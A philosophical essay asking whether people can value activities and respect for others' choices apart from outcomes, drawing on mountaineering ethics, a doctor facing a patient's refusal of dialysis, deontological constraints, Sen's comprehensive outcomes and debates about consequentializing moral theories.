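Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that pleasure depends on wanting something other than pleasure. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food. Likewise, a climber with no interest in mountains would take no special pleasure in reaching a summit.

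Butler's claim is too general, since a warm bath or the smell of a rose can please someone who had no desire for it. Elliott Sober, in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992), adds that a desire for food might itself come from a desire for pleasure, if the person has learned that eating is pleasant. And the climber's other desire may be for the summit, not the climbing. So Butler gives good reason to think that people who enjoy an achievement also want something besides the enjoyment, but not that they want it for its own sake or that they want the process.

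Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too strong. He called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. A climber who checks every few minutes whether she is enjoying herself will probably enjoy herself less. Sidgwick didn't think this refuted hedonism, because a sensible hedonist can let himself become absorbed in other things. The paradox concerns guidance, the last of the three tests, because telling someone in the middle of a climb to enjoy herself would be poor advice even if enjoyment were all that mattered.

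Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes other states that people can't reach by aiming directly at them, which he calls essentially by-products. People can't fall asleep by trying hard, though a pill may work, and nobody becomes spontaneous by making an effort. Elster uses the idea to criticize theorists who recommend political participation mainly for its effects on the participants. People may gain self-respect from a campaign, but they gain it because they care about the cause, so self-respect can't be the main purpose of campaigning.

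Someone who climbs a ridge only to have a story to tell at parties will have one, but it will probably be worse than if she had cared about the climb. But someone who climbs only for exercise gets just as fit as someone who climbs for its own sake. To find out whether fitness is a climber's reason, we can tell her that a rowing machine would make her fitter and see whether she switches. Some people would switch, and those who carry on climbing had another reason.

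The appeal to stories also raises the question of what the stories are for. MacIver has a stock of anecdotes he would like to share, but they seem to him like "means without an end attached", and he wonders whether you can just tell people things. If you can, telling stories needs no further purpose, and it is hard to see why climbing would need one.

### Wishes with an evolutionary history

Someone could object that our wishes must really be about achieving things, because evolution gave them to us for what they achieved. Good stories about a climb, for example, win friends, and friends help people survive and raise children. In the discussion under his post, the LessWrong author said that one can trace the wish to climb back to party stories, or further back to genetic fitness, and that any stopping point is arbitrary. He thought the only "bedrock" is that someone who wants to climb a mountain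 isn't analysing those consequences.

That last step is too quick. A man who locks his front door may not be thinking about burglars, but he locks it because of them, and he would stop if he moved to an island that had none. What someone would do if the consequences disappeared is better evidence of why she acts than what she is thinking at the time. But this evidence supports the author against the evolutionary objection. People drink calorie-free sweet drinks and have sex using contraception, and they want to even though they know that the result which explains the desire won't follow.

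The objection also assumes that selection for results would produce desires for results. Play can have valuable results even when the player isn't seeking them. A kitten can't aim at the hunting skills it will need next year, but if it likes pouncing on string, it gets some practice. The physicist Richard Feynman worked out the motion of a wobbling plate for fun, and by his own account this led to the work that won him a Nobel Prize.

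The post's author called wishes about doing and wishes about results "equally legitimate" because they share a messy origin. A shared origin doesn't show that either kind is legitimate, since evolution presumably gave us spite as well, and both kinds might be equally suspect. A reader replied that people often want things that turn out to be bad ideas, and that they have conflicting desires and can't pursue them all. They therefore need a way to decide between wishes of either kind.

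### When a good activity costs too much

George Mallory, who died on Everest in 1924, said that he wanted to climb it "because it's there". In *What's the Value of Mountaineering?*, Moollan thinks mountaineering needs an explanation, even though people do many things without any obvious value, because it is costly and kills people every season. Mallory may not have needed a further reason for wanting to climb Everest, but that doesn't settle whether he should have gone, because he also had a wife and three children.

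*A Plea for Risk* (Ebert and Robertson, 2013) defends mountaineering while taking its danger seriously. It reports about 6.3 deaths per million hours of exposure on Denali in Alaska, compared with roughly 3.4 to 8.5 for motorcycling and 0.5 for cycling, though these comparison rates come from different countries and decades. If every hour of a three-week expedition counts as exposure, the Denali figure means about a 0.3% (1 in 315) chance of death, and about 3% over ten such expeditions. Sport climbing is much safer, while some kinds of alpine climbing are extremely dangerous. The alpinist Steve House has said that 19 people he shared a rope with have since died.

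A common defence of mountaineering is that its other goods, such as courage or contact with nature, outweigh the risks. Kevin Krein holds a version of this view, in which risk is only a means to those goods. He points out that people who want a thrill can get one more easily by driving fast. Ebert and Robertson reply that an exposed climb brings a different kind of exhilaration, and that the risk is part of it. They mention Louis Lachenal, who could no longer climb seriously after suffering frostbite on the first ascent of Annapurna. According to his friend Lionel Terray, Lachenal tried dangerous driving as a substitute, without success. Ebert and Robertson conclude that mountaineering can be justified partly because it is risky.

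They don't claim that taking risks is always good. In their central case, the climber has good evidence that she can manage the route, climbs it skilfully and gets through. Someone who survives a reckless climb by luck doesn't meet this standard. So the value they describe depends partly on a result, overcoming the danger. When she leaves the hut, she has to decide based only on the probability of that result.

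It is also unclear whether climbers value the danger itself or the difficulty that usually comes with it. Most of them wait for good weather and carry ropes, which would be odd if more danger always made a climb better. Suppose a rescue drone secretly follows a climber up a ridge and would catch her if she fell. She makes the same moves and feels the same fear as she would without it. Ebert and Robertson think the experience has its value when it comes from actually taking and overcoming risks, so on their account this climb lacks something. If she learned about the drone afterwards and didn't mind, her reaction would be evidence against them. But if she felt cheated, they could explain both her reaction and her use of a rope by saying that she wants a real risk, but one she can probably manage.

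They also find it hard to see how danger could make mountaineering unjustified when it is part of what gives mountaineering its value. But a feature that gives an activity value can also be a reason against doing it. The noise of fireworks, for example, is part of the fun and also a reason not to let them off beside a hospital. The argument gives good grounds for thinking that danger doesn't rule out every climb, but whether a particular climb is justified still depends on what else is at stake.

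Imagine two equally skilled climbers who love climbing equally and are planning the same expedition. One has no dependants and the other has a two-year-old daughter. The climb may be worth as much to the mother as to the other climber, but her 1 in 315 chance of dying is also her daughter's chance of losing her, and the daughter didn't choose that risk. The mother may decide to stay at home without concluding that climbing is worth less than she thought.

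She may also be able to reconsider what she wants from climbing. Richardson, in *Practical reasoning about final ends*, argues that people can reason about their final ends, not only the means to them. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* describes how someone can make a guiding end more specific in the way that best fits her other ends. If the parent finds that she most loves moving well on rock, she can give up Denali for short, well-protected routes near home and lose little. If only the high mountains will satisfy her, she would lose much of what she wanted by making that change, and she has to decide whether the climbing is worth the risk to her daughter.

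## Respecting other people's wishes

Adults have opinions about what other people may do to them, and anyone who wants to respect those opinions has a goal that depends partly on someone else. *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete* gives this goal as an example of a wish that isn't for a result, but it might be a wish for any of several results.

Suppose a woman's kidneys are failing. Dialysis, in which a machine cleans her blood for about four hours three times a week, would probably give her several more years. Without it she will probably die within months. She understands this but refuses dialysis because she would rather spend the time in her garden than on a ward. Her doctor thinks she is making a mistake but wants to respect her wishes. If his goal is a state of the world, we should be able to say which state it is.

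### Looking for the state the doctor wants

The doctor can fail to respect the patient even if her wish comes true and she is not on dialysis, so that obvious candidate for the end state is not enough. Suppose he tells a nurse to sedate her and connect her to the machine, but the power fails before the nurse arrives.

He could also change her wish. If his only goal is that her wish comes true, whatever it is, he can lie to her that kidney failure is an agonising way to die, or drug her so that she looks forward to dialysis. She then asks for dialysis and lives longer, and her wish is fulfilled. To prevent this, we might require him to fulfil the wish she had on Monday. But on Thursday she may meet a patient who gardens happily between sessions and change her mind, and he would then have to refuse her the dialysis she now wants.

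So he needs to distinguish between ways of changing her mind. In *The Conversive Theory of Respect*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2021) argues that language gives people a special way of influencing one another, and that to respect someone is to be firmly committed to treating her as a partner in that kind of exchange. On this view, the doctor may argue with the patient and introduce her to the gardener, but he may not drug her or lie to her. The permitted and forbidden methods could leave her with the same wish, so the difference lies in how she came to have it.

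Perhaps the doctor wants as many wishes as possible to come true. The patient also wants to finish her pond and dance at her granddaughter's wedding, and dialysis would help with both. Her husband and three children want her to accept it. If he counts all these wishes equally, he should probably force dialysis on her. He could count only people's wishes about what is done to their own bodies, which would exclude the pond, the wedding and her family's wishes. But then his goal is closer to protecting a right, and he might say he wants doctors to force treatment on as few people as possible.

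This goal can also require him to force dialysis on her. Suppose the hospital has one free machine, and two colleagues on the next ward plan to use it that day on two men who have also refused. The doctor can't talk them out of it or hide the machine. But they won't disconnect a patient who is already using it, so he can stop them by keeping the woman on it all day. That would mean one violation instead of two. Nozick called this kind of goal a "utilitarianism of rights".

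*On Defending Deontology* (McNaughton and Rawling, 1998) describes the problem with defending respect by saying how valuable it is. A consequentialist can agree that disrespect is very bad, and then ask why you wouldn't treat one person disrespectfully to prevent the same treatment of two others. McNaughton and Rawling call this the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner" because it can absorb any value that opponents of consequentialism propose.

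A natural repair is to limit the doctor's goal to his own conduct, so that he wants there to be no violations by him. *Deontology*, a survey by the same two philosophers, illustrates the change with parents. If all parents share the aim that parents look after their children, a mother should neglect her own child whenever this would increase total parental care. She shouldn't if each parent instead has the separate aim of looking after their own child.

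However, a doctor who forced treatment on someone twenty years ago can no longer achieve a career without violations. If he still wants to do as well as he can, he will try to keep the number low, and he may then commit one violation to avoid committing more. Suppose he knows that next month he will work under a domineering consultant, who will get him to connect two unwilling patients to dialysis. Nobody else on that ward would obey the consultant, and the doctor can't resign in time. If he forces dialysis on the woman today, the hospital will suspend him.

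| | Violations by anyone | Violations by him, ever | Violations by him, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colleagues need the machine: he leaves her alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two colleagues need the machine: he connects her | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He will give in next month: he leaves her alone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| He will give in next month: he connects her | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out the old violation, which he can't change. Only the goal of no violations by him today requires him to leave her alone in both cases. Philosophers who restate constraints as rankings of outcomes accept goals like this one, which mention a person and a time, and can get the right choices from them.

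But the patient might be surprised to hear that he left her alone to keep today's record clean, since she would expect his reason to be about her. He could also achieve the goal easily, by going home at noon without telling her that dialysis exists. And what counts as a violation depends on what she says, so he can't know what the goal rules out until he has listened to her.

### A person as an end

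Kant had an explanation of why such attempts go wrong. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished ends that we produce from an end that already exists. A doctor might produce a cured patient, but the patient herself already exists, and he can act for her sake without trying to bring her, or more people like her, into existence. Kant said we should think of such an end negatively, as something we must never act against.

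He also said that things with a price can be exchanged for something equivalent, whereas persons have a dignity that is above all price. If this is right, sparing the two men on the next ward doesn't make up for what the doctor does to the woman. Nozick drew on Kant when he argued that rights are side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. Portmore (2021) points out in *Consequentializing Constraints* that side constraints apply even when a person's goal is to reduce the number of times he himself breaks them. So the doctor is not permitted to connect her in order to get himself suspended.

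Kant's principle forbids treating people merely as means. In Portmore's version, someone does this by using a person for some purpose without her free and informed consent, when she could reasonably refuse to give it. She can reasonably refuse if her reasons against being used are at least as strong as any other individual's reasons for it. The doctor treats the woman on the machine merely as a means, because the doctor needs her body there to keep the machine busy, and she suffers as much as either of the men would.

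It is odder to say that he uses her merely as a means if he forces dialysis on her to save her life, because he is acting for her sake. He does override her capacity to set her own ends. Kant calls this capacity humanity and thinks it gives persons their dignity.

The comparison between individuals comes from Nozick's point that each person has only one life. Portmore illustrates this with someone who inflicts a severe ten-minute headache on one man to spare five others a mild ten-minute headache each. Even if fifty minutes of mild headache would be as bad as ten minutes of severe headache, nobody has a headache for fifty minutes. Similarly, nobody on the next ward undergoes two forced treatments.

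This doesn't prove that numbers never matter. One of the two men could complain that the doctor would have made the same decision if the other man had been there alone, as if his own presence made no difference. *Deontology* raises this problem for T. M. Scanlon's theory, which judges right and wrong by principles nobody could reasonably reject. Because the theory takes individual complaints into account, it has to account for this one too.

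Few people think that the ban on forced treatment has no exceptions. If a teaspoon of one unwilling patient's blood would stop an epidemic, most of us would probably let the doctor take it. Someone who believes in side constraints can allow this by describing the forbidden act more precisely. In one of Portmore's examples, a constraint forbids any act with a probability n of murdering someone unless it saves at least n × 1,000 lives. Suppose spinning a wheel is certain to save 499 people but has a 0.5 chance of killing a bystander. The constraint forbids spinning it, because the spin would have to save at least 500. A constraint with a numerical threshold looks a lot like weighing one thing against another, but this threshold is far too high to let the doctor force dialysis on one patient to spare two.

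### Promoting respect and honouring it

In his 1991 essay *Consequentialism*, Pettit distinguished promoting a value from honouring it. A person promotes respect by bringing about as much of it as possible, using whatever means work, and honours it by acting respectfully even when that leaves less respect in the world. He thinks people should promote values, and honour them only when doing so promotes them.

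In the later *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) describes honouring as a kind of promotion too, saying that someone who honours respect in effect promotes his own delivery of respect. But the two can require different acts of the doctor who will give in next month. To promote his own delivery of respect over his career, he might have to connect the woman today, whereas honouring respect means leaving her alone. Pettit might answer that a doctor prepared to connect her for that reason wouldn't be delivering respect to anyone.

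This answer would fit Pettit's view of respect. He compares respect to air conditioning that keeps a room within certain temperatures. The room is comfortable today and would also have been comfortable in hotter weather. Similarly, I respect you if I let you make your own decisions and would still do so in a wide range of other circumstances. Suppose the doctor leaves his patient alone because it is Friday afternoon and he wants to go home. She gets what she asked for, but he hasn't respected her, because he would have connected her on a Thursday.

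So a consequentialist who wants to promote respect has a reason to commit himself to respecting people without calculating the results each time. Pettit argues that if I have to work out whether helping a friend would promote friendship overall, I'm not giving him friendship, and he thinks respect works the same way. The doctor should leave the decision to the patient because it is hers, without checking whether this produces the most respect in the hospital. He should still be ready to reconsider if a "red flag" goes up. Pettit's examples are a friend who asks for help moving a body instead of furniture, and a parent whose choices you would normally respect but who is about to beat a child. You don't need to look for red flags each time, as long as you would notice one.

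A doctor could follow this advice without calculating at the bedside, but he would have to know whether his patient's death counts as a red flag. If it does, she may not make the decision she most wants to make. Pettit can say that it doesn't, since he thinks that respect for people as equals may be the most important good of its kind, and that it requires leaving them a range of personal choices protected by law or custom. That gives the right answer about dialysis. It also puts a very high value on respect, and the doctor would still need a further reason not to disrespect one patient if doing so would win respect for many.

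Pettit doubts that such cases can arise. If the doctor behaves disrespectfully, he asks, how could that make other people respectful, when they would need respectful attitudes and not just better behaviour? This is a good answer to the case with one machine, because keeping the machine busy stops two colleagues without making them any more respectful. (It still spares the two men, so it doesn't help anyone whose goal is to reduce violations.)

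But disrespect can change attitudes too. In the Tuskegee study, American government researchers left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades and deceived them about it. The outcry after a journalist exposed the study in 1972 led to new rules on research and to the Belmont Report of 1979, whose first principle is respect for persons. It would plainly have been wrong to start such a study to cause such an outcry. Pettit has further replies, such as that doing something repugnant may corrupt the person who does it or weaken a useful rule. These may well be true in most cases, but they make the wrongness depend on side effects, and the men had a complaint about what the researchers did to them whatever the side effects were.

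McNaughton and Rawling start from that complaint. Following the philosopher W. D. Ross, they hold that what is right doesn't depend only on how good the outcomes are. A man who has promised to help Jane owes her his help even if John would benefit more, and people can also have direct claims on us without a promise, such as a claim not to be tortured. Likewise, the patient has a claim not to have her doctor force dialysis on her. They don't derive such claims from anything more basic, but they point out that consequentialists don't do so for the duty to increase the good either, and that every justification has to stop somewhere. This seems a fair defence, though it won't persuade someone who starts out convinced that fewer violations must be better.

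McNaughton and Rawling also reject Thomas Nagel's attempt to explain constraints by the value of a state. Drawing on Warren Quinn and Frances Kamm, Nagel argued that it is good to be inviolable, meaning that nobody may treat you in certain ways even to prevent more such treatment. He reasoned that we would all be worse off without this status and concluded that we have it. McNaughton and Rawling object that something can be good without being the case. The absence of suffering would be good, but there is plenty of suffering. They add that no choice can make people inviolable. The doctor can force dialysis on his patient, but he can't make doing so permissible or impermissible, so her inviolability isn't a state he could try to bring about.

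Even so, constraints remain hard to explain. According to Bruns (2021), anyone who wants to show that constraints are rational has to appeal to a value that reducing the number of harms doesn't further. But caring about that value can seem callous when more people face severe harm. Bruns answers that our moral standing has priority over what might happen to us. The woman and the two men have the same standing, so none of them can demand that the doctor sacrifice one of the others. But the men might reasonably say that they would rather have less standing and avoid the needle.

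Railton (1984), in *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality*, doubts that an appeal to respect for persons can settle the dispute. Consequentialists have their own idea of respect, that each person's good has an equal claim on us. By that standard, the doctor who leaves the woman alone shows too little respect for the two men. Both ideas can fairly be called respect, but the woman was relying on only one of them when she refused.

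### Caring about the patient herself

Some philosophers think that even asking which states we want is a mistake, because concern for people should come before concern for states. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), Michael Stocker imagines that you are bored in hospital and your friend Smith visits. You thank him warmly, but gradually realise that he came only because he thought it was his duty. You would feel no better if he had come because the visit would produce the most good, since in both cases you were not his reason for coming.

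Elizabeth Anderson argues more generally, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), that to value a person is to love, respect or admire her, or to care about her in some other way. She also argues that most states of affairs matter to us only because we care about the people and things in them. The doctor hopes his patient won't be in pain next month because he cares about her. If he had started from a general wish for painless months, it wouldn't have mattered to him which patient had them.

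According to Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), someone who values friendship may want there to be more of it in the world, but mostly he sees reason to be loyal to his friends and to spend time with them. If he betrayed one friend to make several new ones, we wouldn't take that as a sign of how much he valued friendship. Similarly, the doctor wouldn't show how much he valued respect by connecting the woman in order to protect two strangers' right to refuse.

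Consequentialists answer that a theory of which acts are right needn't supply our motives. Norcross (1997) argues in *Consequentialism and commitment* that a consequentialist can act directly on natural affection, and can be truly committed to particular people without deceiving himself. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to a life that does good, but not to any one way of making decisions. He may even do the most good by developing a character that sometimes leads him to do what he knows is not for the best. He could visit the patient because he likes her and wants to hear about the garden.

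This deals with Smith, who had the wrong motive, but it doesn't remove the worry completely, because the visitor's habit of acting on affection still has to be justified by its results. But a decent friend's visits also depend on their results, since he would stop coming if they exhausted her. It matters which results would make him stop. If he would stop because she needed to sleep, he cares about her, but if he would stop because two strangers on another ward would enjoy his company slightly more, she might reasonably think less of the friendship. Consequentialists can say that a man so easily drawn away would be a poor friend and would do less good over a lifetime. They are probably right, but she would think less of the friendship without doing that calculation.

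### When she decides what the goal requires

On Monday, the doctor doesn't know whether respecting his patient's wishes will mean that she is on dialysis by Friday. She may refuse again, accept, try it for a month or ask for a machine at home. He can't name the end state in advance, but he can adopt the conditional goal of acting on whatever she decides. This goal describes a set of histories in which his actions match her decision. If she can only accept or refuse, there are two ways to achieve it, dialysis after she accepts and no dialysis after she refuses.

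The goal works well as long as he can't influence her decision. But suppose he gives a value of 10 to a match between her decision and his action, and a value of 5 to her survival. The total is 10 if she refuses and he leaves her alone, and 15 if she accepts and he connects her. Connecting her against her will scores only 5, so he won't do that. But if she would otherwise refuse, he would gain 5 by lying to her until she accepts and then connecting her as she asked.

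We could remove the temptation by giving both matches a value of 10, so that he doesn't care which way she decides. Then he has no reason to lie to her, but he also has no reason to introduce her to the patient who gardens between sessions, though a good doctor would. So adjusting the numbers for the two matches can't separate honest persuasion from dishonest. The goal has to require that she decides freely and knows the facts. It also has to require that he asks her, because a doctor who avoids the subject never acts against her decision.

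"Act accordingly" is also too broad. If she asks him to connect her nephew to the machine to see what it is like, respect for her wishes doesn't require him to do it. Even in her own treatment, he can respect a refusal just by leaving her alone, but granting a request takes his help, which he may have reasons not to give. Kidney failure can also cause confusion. If she refuses the machine on Monday while her mind is clear, then asks for it a week later when she no longer knows what year it is, the conditional goal doesn't specify which decision he should follow.

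We can add a clause for each of these problems, and hospitals do something like this with consent forms and advance directives. But some of her instructions will still leave him unsure what she wants. If she says that she will accept treatment as long as she can still garden, he has to ask whether two afternoons a week would be enough. The mountain guide who wasn't told what counted as climbing also had to keep asking. In his case the vague instruction was a nuisance, because the climber might have wanted to think about the rock. The patient probably wants her doctor to ask, since being asked is part of deciding for herself. (In experiments, many people will even give up money to keep a decision in their own hands.)

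In the discussion under *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete*, the author distinguished caring about an action or its consequences from caring that someone else can choose, which the author called a "second-order" goal.

Wanting a patient to be able to choose is a different goal from wanting what she wants. Two doctors with the same second-order goal, that their patients be able to choose, will do opposite things if one patient accepts dialysis and the other refuses. A doctor can also respect his patient's refusal while hoping that she will change her mind.

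However, a second-order goal can also be a goal about results. Suppose the doctor wants her to have as much power to choose as possible. Dialysis would probably give her several more years of decisions about her garden, her money and her family, rather than a few months. Knowing that his goal concerns her power to choose doesn't tell him what to do, because promoting that power would mean overriding this one choice for the sake of the thousands that would follow, while honouring it would mean leaving this choice to her.

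## Counting the process as part of the outcome

A doctor who withholds dialysis because his patient has refused it could say that he is still aiming at an outcome, one in which she decided and he did as she asked. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people's preferences can depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it, and that a theory of maximising behaviour can include such preferences.

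In Sen's example, a guest arrives at a garden party and sees which chair is the most comfortable. He would be delighted if a bossy host made him sit in it, but if he has to choose for himself, he takes a plainer one.

An observer who recorded only where people sat would find the guest inconsistent, since he likes the comfortable chair best but doesn't take it. Sen calls the final seating arrangement the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes how the arrangement came about. The guest would most like to take the comfortable chair because the host insists, then to take the plain chair, and least like to grab the comfortable chair. Nobody insists, so he can only grab the comfortable chair or take the plain one, and he takes the plain one because he ranks that higher. He is therefore maximising, although no ranking of the chairs alone fits his preferences, just as no ranking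 of places fitted those of the climber who would rather stay at home than fly to the summit.

The wider description also makes sense of choices that depend on what else is available. In another of Sen's examples, a polite guest takes nothing from a fruit bowl with one apple in it, but would take an apple if there were two. Standard models of rational choice rule this out, because a second apple shouldn't make him prefer the first one to nothing. If we describe his options more fully, he has an ordinary ranking. He most prefers to take an apple and leave one for somebody else, then to take nothing, and then to take the last apple.

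Sen also asks less of someone who maximises than many economists do, because people often have to choose before they have finished comparing their options. Suppose a climber can't say whether a hard route in the rain would be better than, worse than or just as good as an easy one in sunshine. Then neither route is best, in the sense of being at least as good as the other. As Qizilbash (2021) explains in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, Sen requires only that no available option is better than the one she chooses, so she may take either route.

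### Outcomes with a past

Sen uses comprehensive outcomes to evaluate societies as well as the choices of party guests. Someone who fasts and someone who can't get food may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting chose not to eat. A presidential candidate who wants "to win it fairly" wants a comprehensive outcome, because the final count doesn't show whether anyone stuffed the ballot boxes.

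Qizilbash adapts another of Sen's examples, which starts from the fact that women tend to live longer than men. Suppose that without discrimination a woman can expect to live 77 years and a man 71, while with discrimination against the woman they can both expect 74. The total is 148 years either way, so someone who cares only about the total and about sharing it equally will prefer the society that discriminates. Sen thinks it reasonable to count the discrimination as part of the outcome and prefer the other society.

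Whether this makes Sen a consequentialist depends on how much an outcome may include. The economist Kotaro Suzumura classed Sen's approach as consequentialist in 2000 but as non-consequentialist in his last paper on the subject. Qizilbash explains the disagreement by distinguishing narrow consequentialism, based only on culmination outcomes, from broad consequentialism, based on comprehensive ones. Sen finds the label uninteresting and remarks that enemies of consequentialism invented it.

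The terminal histories to which game theorists attach utilities are also comprehensive outcomes, since they record every move. But *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* gives an example in which this record omits something the player cares about. You are arguing with your friend Barbara and have decided to leave the room. If you stayed, she would either shout at you or make her point quietly. You want to slam the door if she would have shouted, and to leave calmly if she wouldn't have. Because you leave, she does neither, so the history in which you slam the door is the same in both cases. A utility function on histories assigns one number to slamming the door and another to leaving calmly, and those numbers can't depend on what she would have done.

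The paper's solution is to add to each outcome what Barbara would have done. There are then six outcomes instead of four, and your preferences can be stated as preferences among them. Pettit's account of respect needs a similar addition. A doctor who left his patient alone on Friday respected her only if he would have done the same on Thursday, and no record of what happened on Friday includes what he would have done on Thursday.

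Assigning utilities to outcomes also requires more than that a player care only about outcomes. According to the paper, he cares only about outcomes if his ranking of two strategies depends only on how likely each makes each outcome. A utility function guarantees this, but it also makes the strengths of his preferences add up. If he prefers the ridge to the gully by 2 and the gully to staying at home by 3, he has to prefer the ridge to staying at home by 5. The paper constructs a three-player game, with players who don't observe all the earlier moves, in which one player cares only about outcomes, yet his preferences don't add up this way.

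Under some technical conditions, the problem can't arise if everyone sees every past move, or if there are only two players and neither forgets what they did or knew. In such games, the usual practice of assigning utilities to the ends of histories assumes only that players care about outcomes. Whether those outcomes include everything the player cares about is a separate question, as the argument with Barbara shows.

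### A recipe for restating moral theories

Philosophers who restate moral theories as rankings of outcomes use much the same method as Sen. James Dreier described it in 1993, in a passage Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. We take the features of an action that a theory considers relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory says people should keep their promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. If it forbids breaking a promise whatever the benefits, we rank any outcome in which the agent breaks one below every outcome in which she doesn't.

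The recipe also works mechanically. We list the options in a situation, find out which ones the theory permits, and rank the outcomes of those options highest. The instruction to choose the best outcome then permits the same options as the theory. Jennie Louise describes a "consequentialist umbrella" that covers theories consequentialists used to oppose. According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Dreier, Portmore and others argue that every plausible moral theory can be restated this way, though Brown disagrees.

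Dreier wanted this because rejecting consequentialism seems to mean saying that we should sometimes do less good than we could, which sounds paradoxical. Defenders of common-sense morality don't have to say that if their view is itself a form of consequentialism. Portmore starts instead from the idea that we affect how the world goes through our actions, so what we have most reason to do depends on which of the available worlds we have most reason to want. These reasons can differ from person to person, so his rankings can too, as the doctors' rankings did when each wanted no violations by himself.

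### Views that no ranking fits

Within a single situation, the recipe works for any theory that permits at least one option. It can fail when the same outcomes are available in different situations, because a ranking has to keep them in the same order. To make this precise, Brown treats the outcome of an action as the whole possible world that would exist if someone performed it. He defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every situation, the right actions are the ones with the highest-ranked worlds.

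Brown's worked example is a theory that lets people settle for less than the best. An option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose someone faces these two situations:

| | Well-being from each option | Least that is acceptable | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | A: 100, B: 80, C: 120 | 96 | A and C | B |
| Situation 2 | A: 100, B: 80, D: 60 | 80 | A and B | D |

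In situation 1, A is right and B is wrong, so A must rank above B. In situation 2, both are right, so they must rank equally. No ranking can satisfy both requirements. The theory still uses a good measure of well-being, but it doesn't require people to maximise that measure or anything else.

A theory also fails Brown's definition if it implies that sometimes every available option is wrong. Suppose a woman has promised each of two friends that she will spend Saturday alone with them, and she believes that breaking a promise is always wrong. On her view, whatever she does will be wrong. But any ranking of a limited number of outcomes has at least one outcome at the top, so a consequentialist has to say that at least one of her options is permissible.

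Theories that give different people different aims fail as well, because Brown's ranking is the same for everyone. One could reply that such people still share a goal, just as two runners both want to win the race. Brown considers a ranking of worlds as seen by particular people, which would allow for this. He objects that it would never matter how my outcomes compare with yours, since nobody has to choose between them. Many different rankings would therefore give the same verdicts, and there would be no single thing that we should all maximise.

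This seems a minor drawback. A consequentialist who mainly wants a ranking that gives the right verdicts can accept several without saying which is the true one. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* offers another solution, arguing that even a consequentialism that is neutral between people can include constraints if it assesses states first-personally. The thought that I am breaking a promise differs from the thought that a certain person is breaking one, even when I am that person.

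The theory about settling for less is harder to rescue, but including the alternatives in the outcome could do it. Choosing B when C was available would then be a different outcome from choosing B when D was available, and only the first would rank below A. Brown considers letting the value of an outcome depend on the alternatives, and again objects that too many rankings would fit. But a complete description of a world would presumably mention what else the person could have done there. If it did, the same world could not be available in two situations with different alternatives, so this kind of conflict could never arise. Brown admits that his model includes choices nobody could face, and that leaving them out might let more theories count as consequentialist.

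### Can a ranking exclude anything?

A thesis that fits every possible theory gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another. In the comments on *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete*, a commenter suggested that the truth of any proposition could count as a consequence, so that if you want to climb a mountain, you want it to be true that you climb it. The author replied that you could equally want it to be true that you follow deontology, and consequentialism would then include its main rival. But deontology could also include consequentialism, by telling you that it is right to follow consequentialism, and the author thought both words would then be empty. The commenter later revised his suggestion, saying that an action isn't a consequence of itself, so people can care about actions apart from their consequences.

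Brown denies that consequentialism is empty, even if "the good" just means whatever we ought to maximise. He compares it to the eighteenth-century theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Even if we define phlogiston as the thing that combustion releases, "combustion releases phlogiston" is false, because there is no such thing. Similarly, "we ought to maximise the good" is false if there isn't exactly one thing that we ought to maximise. Opponents of consequentialism can therefore avoid Dreier's paradox by saying that nothing is "the good" in Brown's sense, rather than that we should sometimes do less good than we could.

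Whether a ranking excludes anything therefore depends on how finely we may describe the outcomes. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome discusses a man called Maurice, whose preferences seem circular. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can defend his preferences by saying that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could only have gone to Rome.

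We can count how much this defence gives away. Maurice could face any of four choices, one for each pair of options and one with all three. If he always picks exactly one option, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. The number that some ranking fits, leaving out ties, depends on what the outcomes include:

| What the outcomes include | Patterns that some ranking fits |
|---|---|
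| Only where he goes | 6 of 24 |
| Where he goes, and whether he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering | 10 of 24 |
| Where he goes, and everything else he could have chosen | 24 of 24 |

Maurice's choices aren't among the 6 patterns that fit a ranking of Rome, mountaineering and home, but they are among the 10 that fit when a cowardly day at home counts as a separate outcome. We can still use the longer ranking to predict a choice. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to a cowardly day at home, so he should go to Rome if offered all three. But if the outcomes include everything else he could have chosen, some ranking will fit whatever he does, so we can't predict anything from the claim that he has one.

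Broome's rule is that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. So there must be some differences to which a rational person is indifferent. Under this rule, climbing to a summit and flying there are different outcomes if it is reasonable to care about climbing it oneself, but starting the climb with the left boot instead of the right doesn't normally make the outcome different. The rule gives rankings some content, but we have to decide what it is reasonable to care about before we can write down the outcomes, so we can't use the ranking to persuade someone who doubts that it is reasonable to care about the process.

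Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin, in *Can redescriptions of outcomes salvage the axioms of decision theory?* (2022), doubt that rules like Broome's are enough. They object that people usually redescribe outcomes just to protect a theory of choice, without support from any other theory. They would accept a redescription if an independent theory explained why the added details matter, and they think Sen's examples meet this demand only imperfectly.

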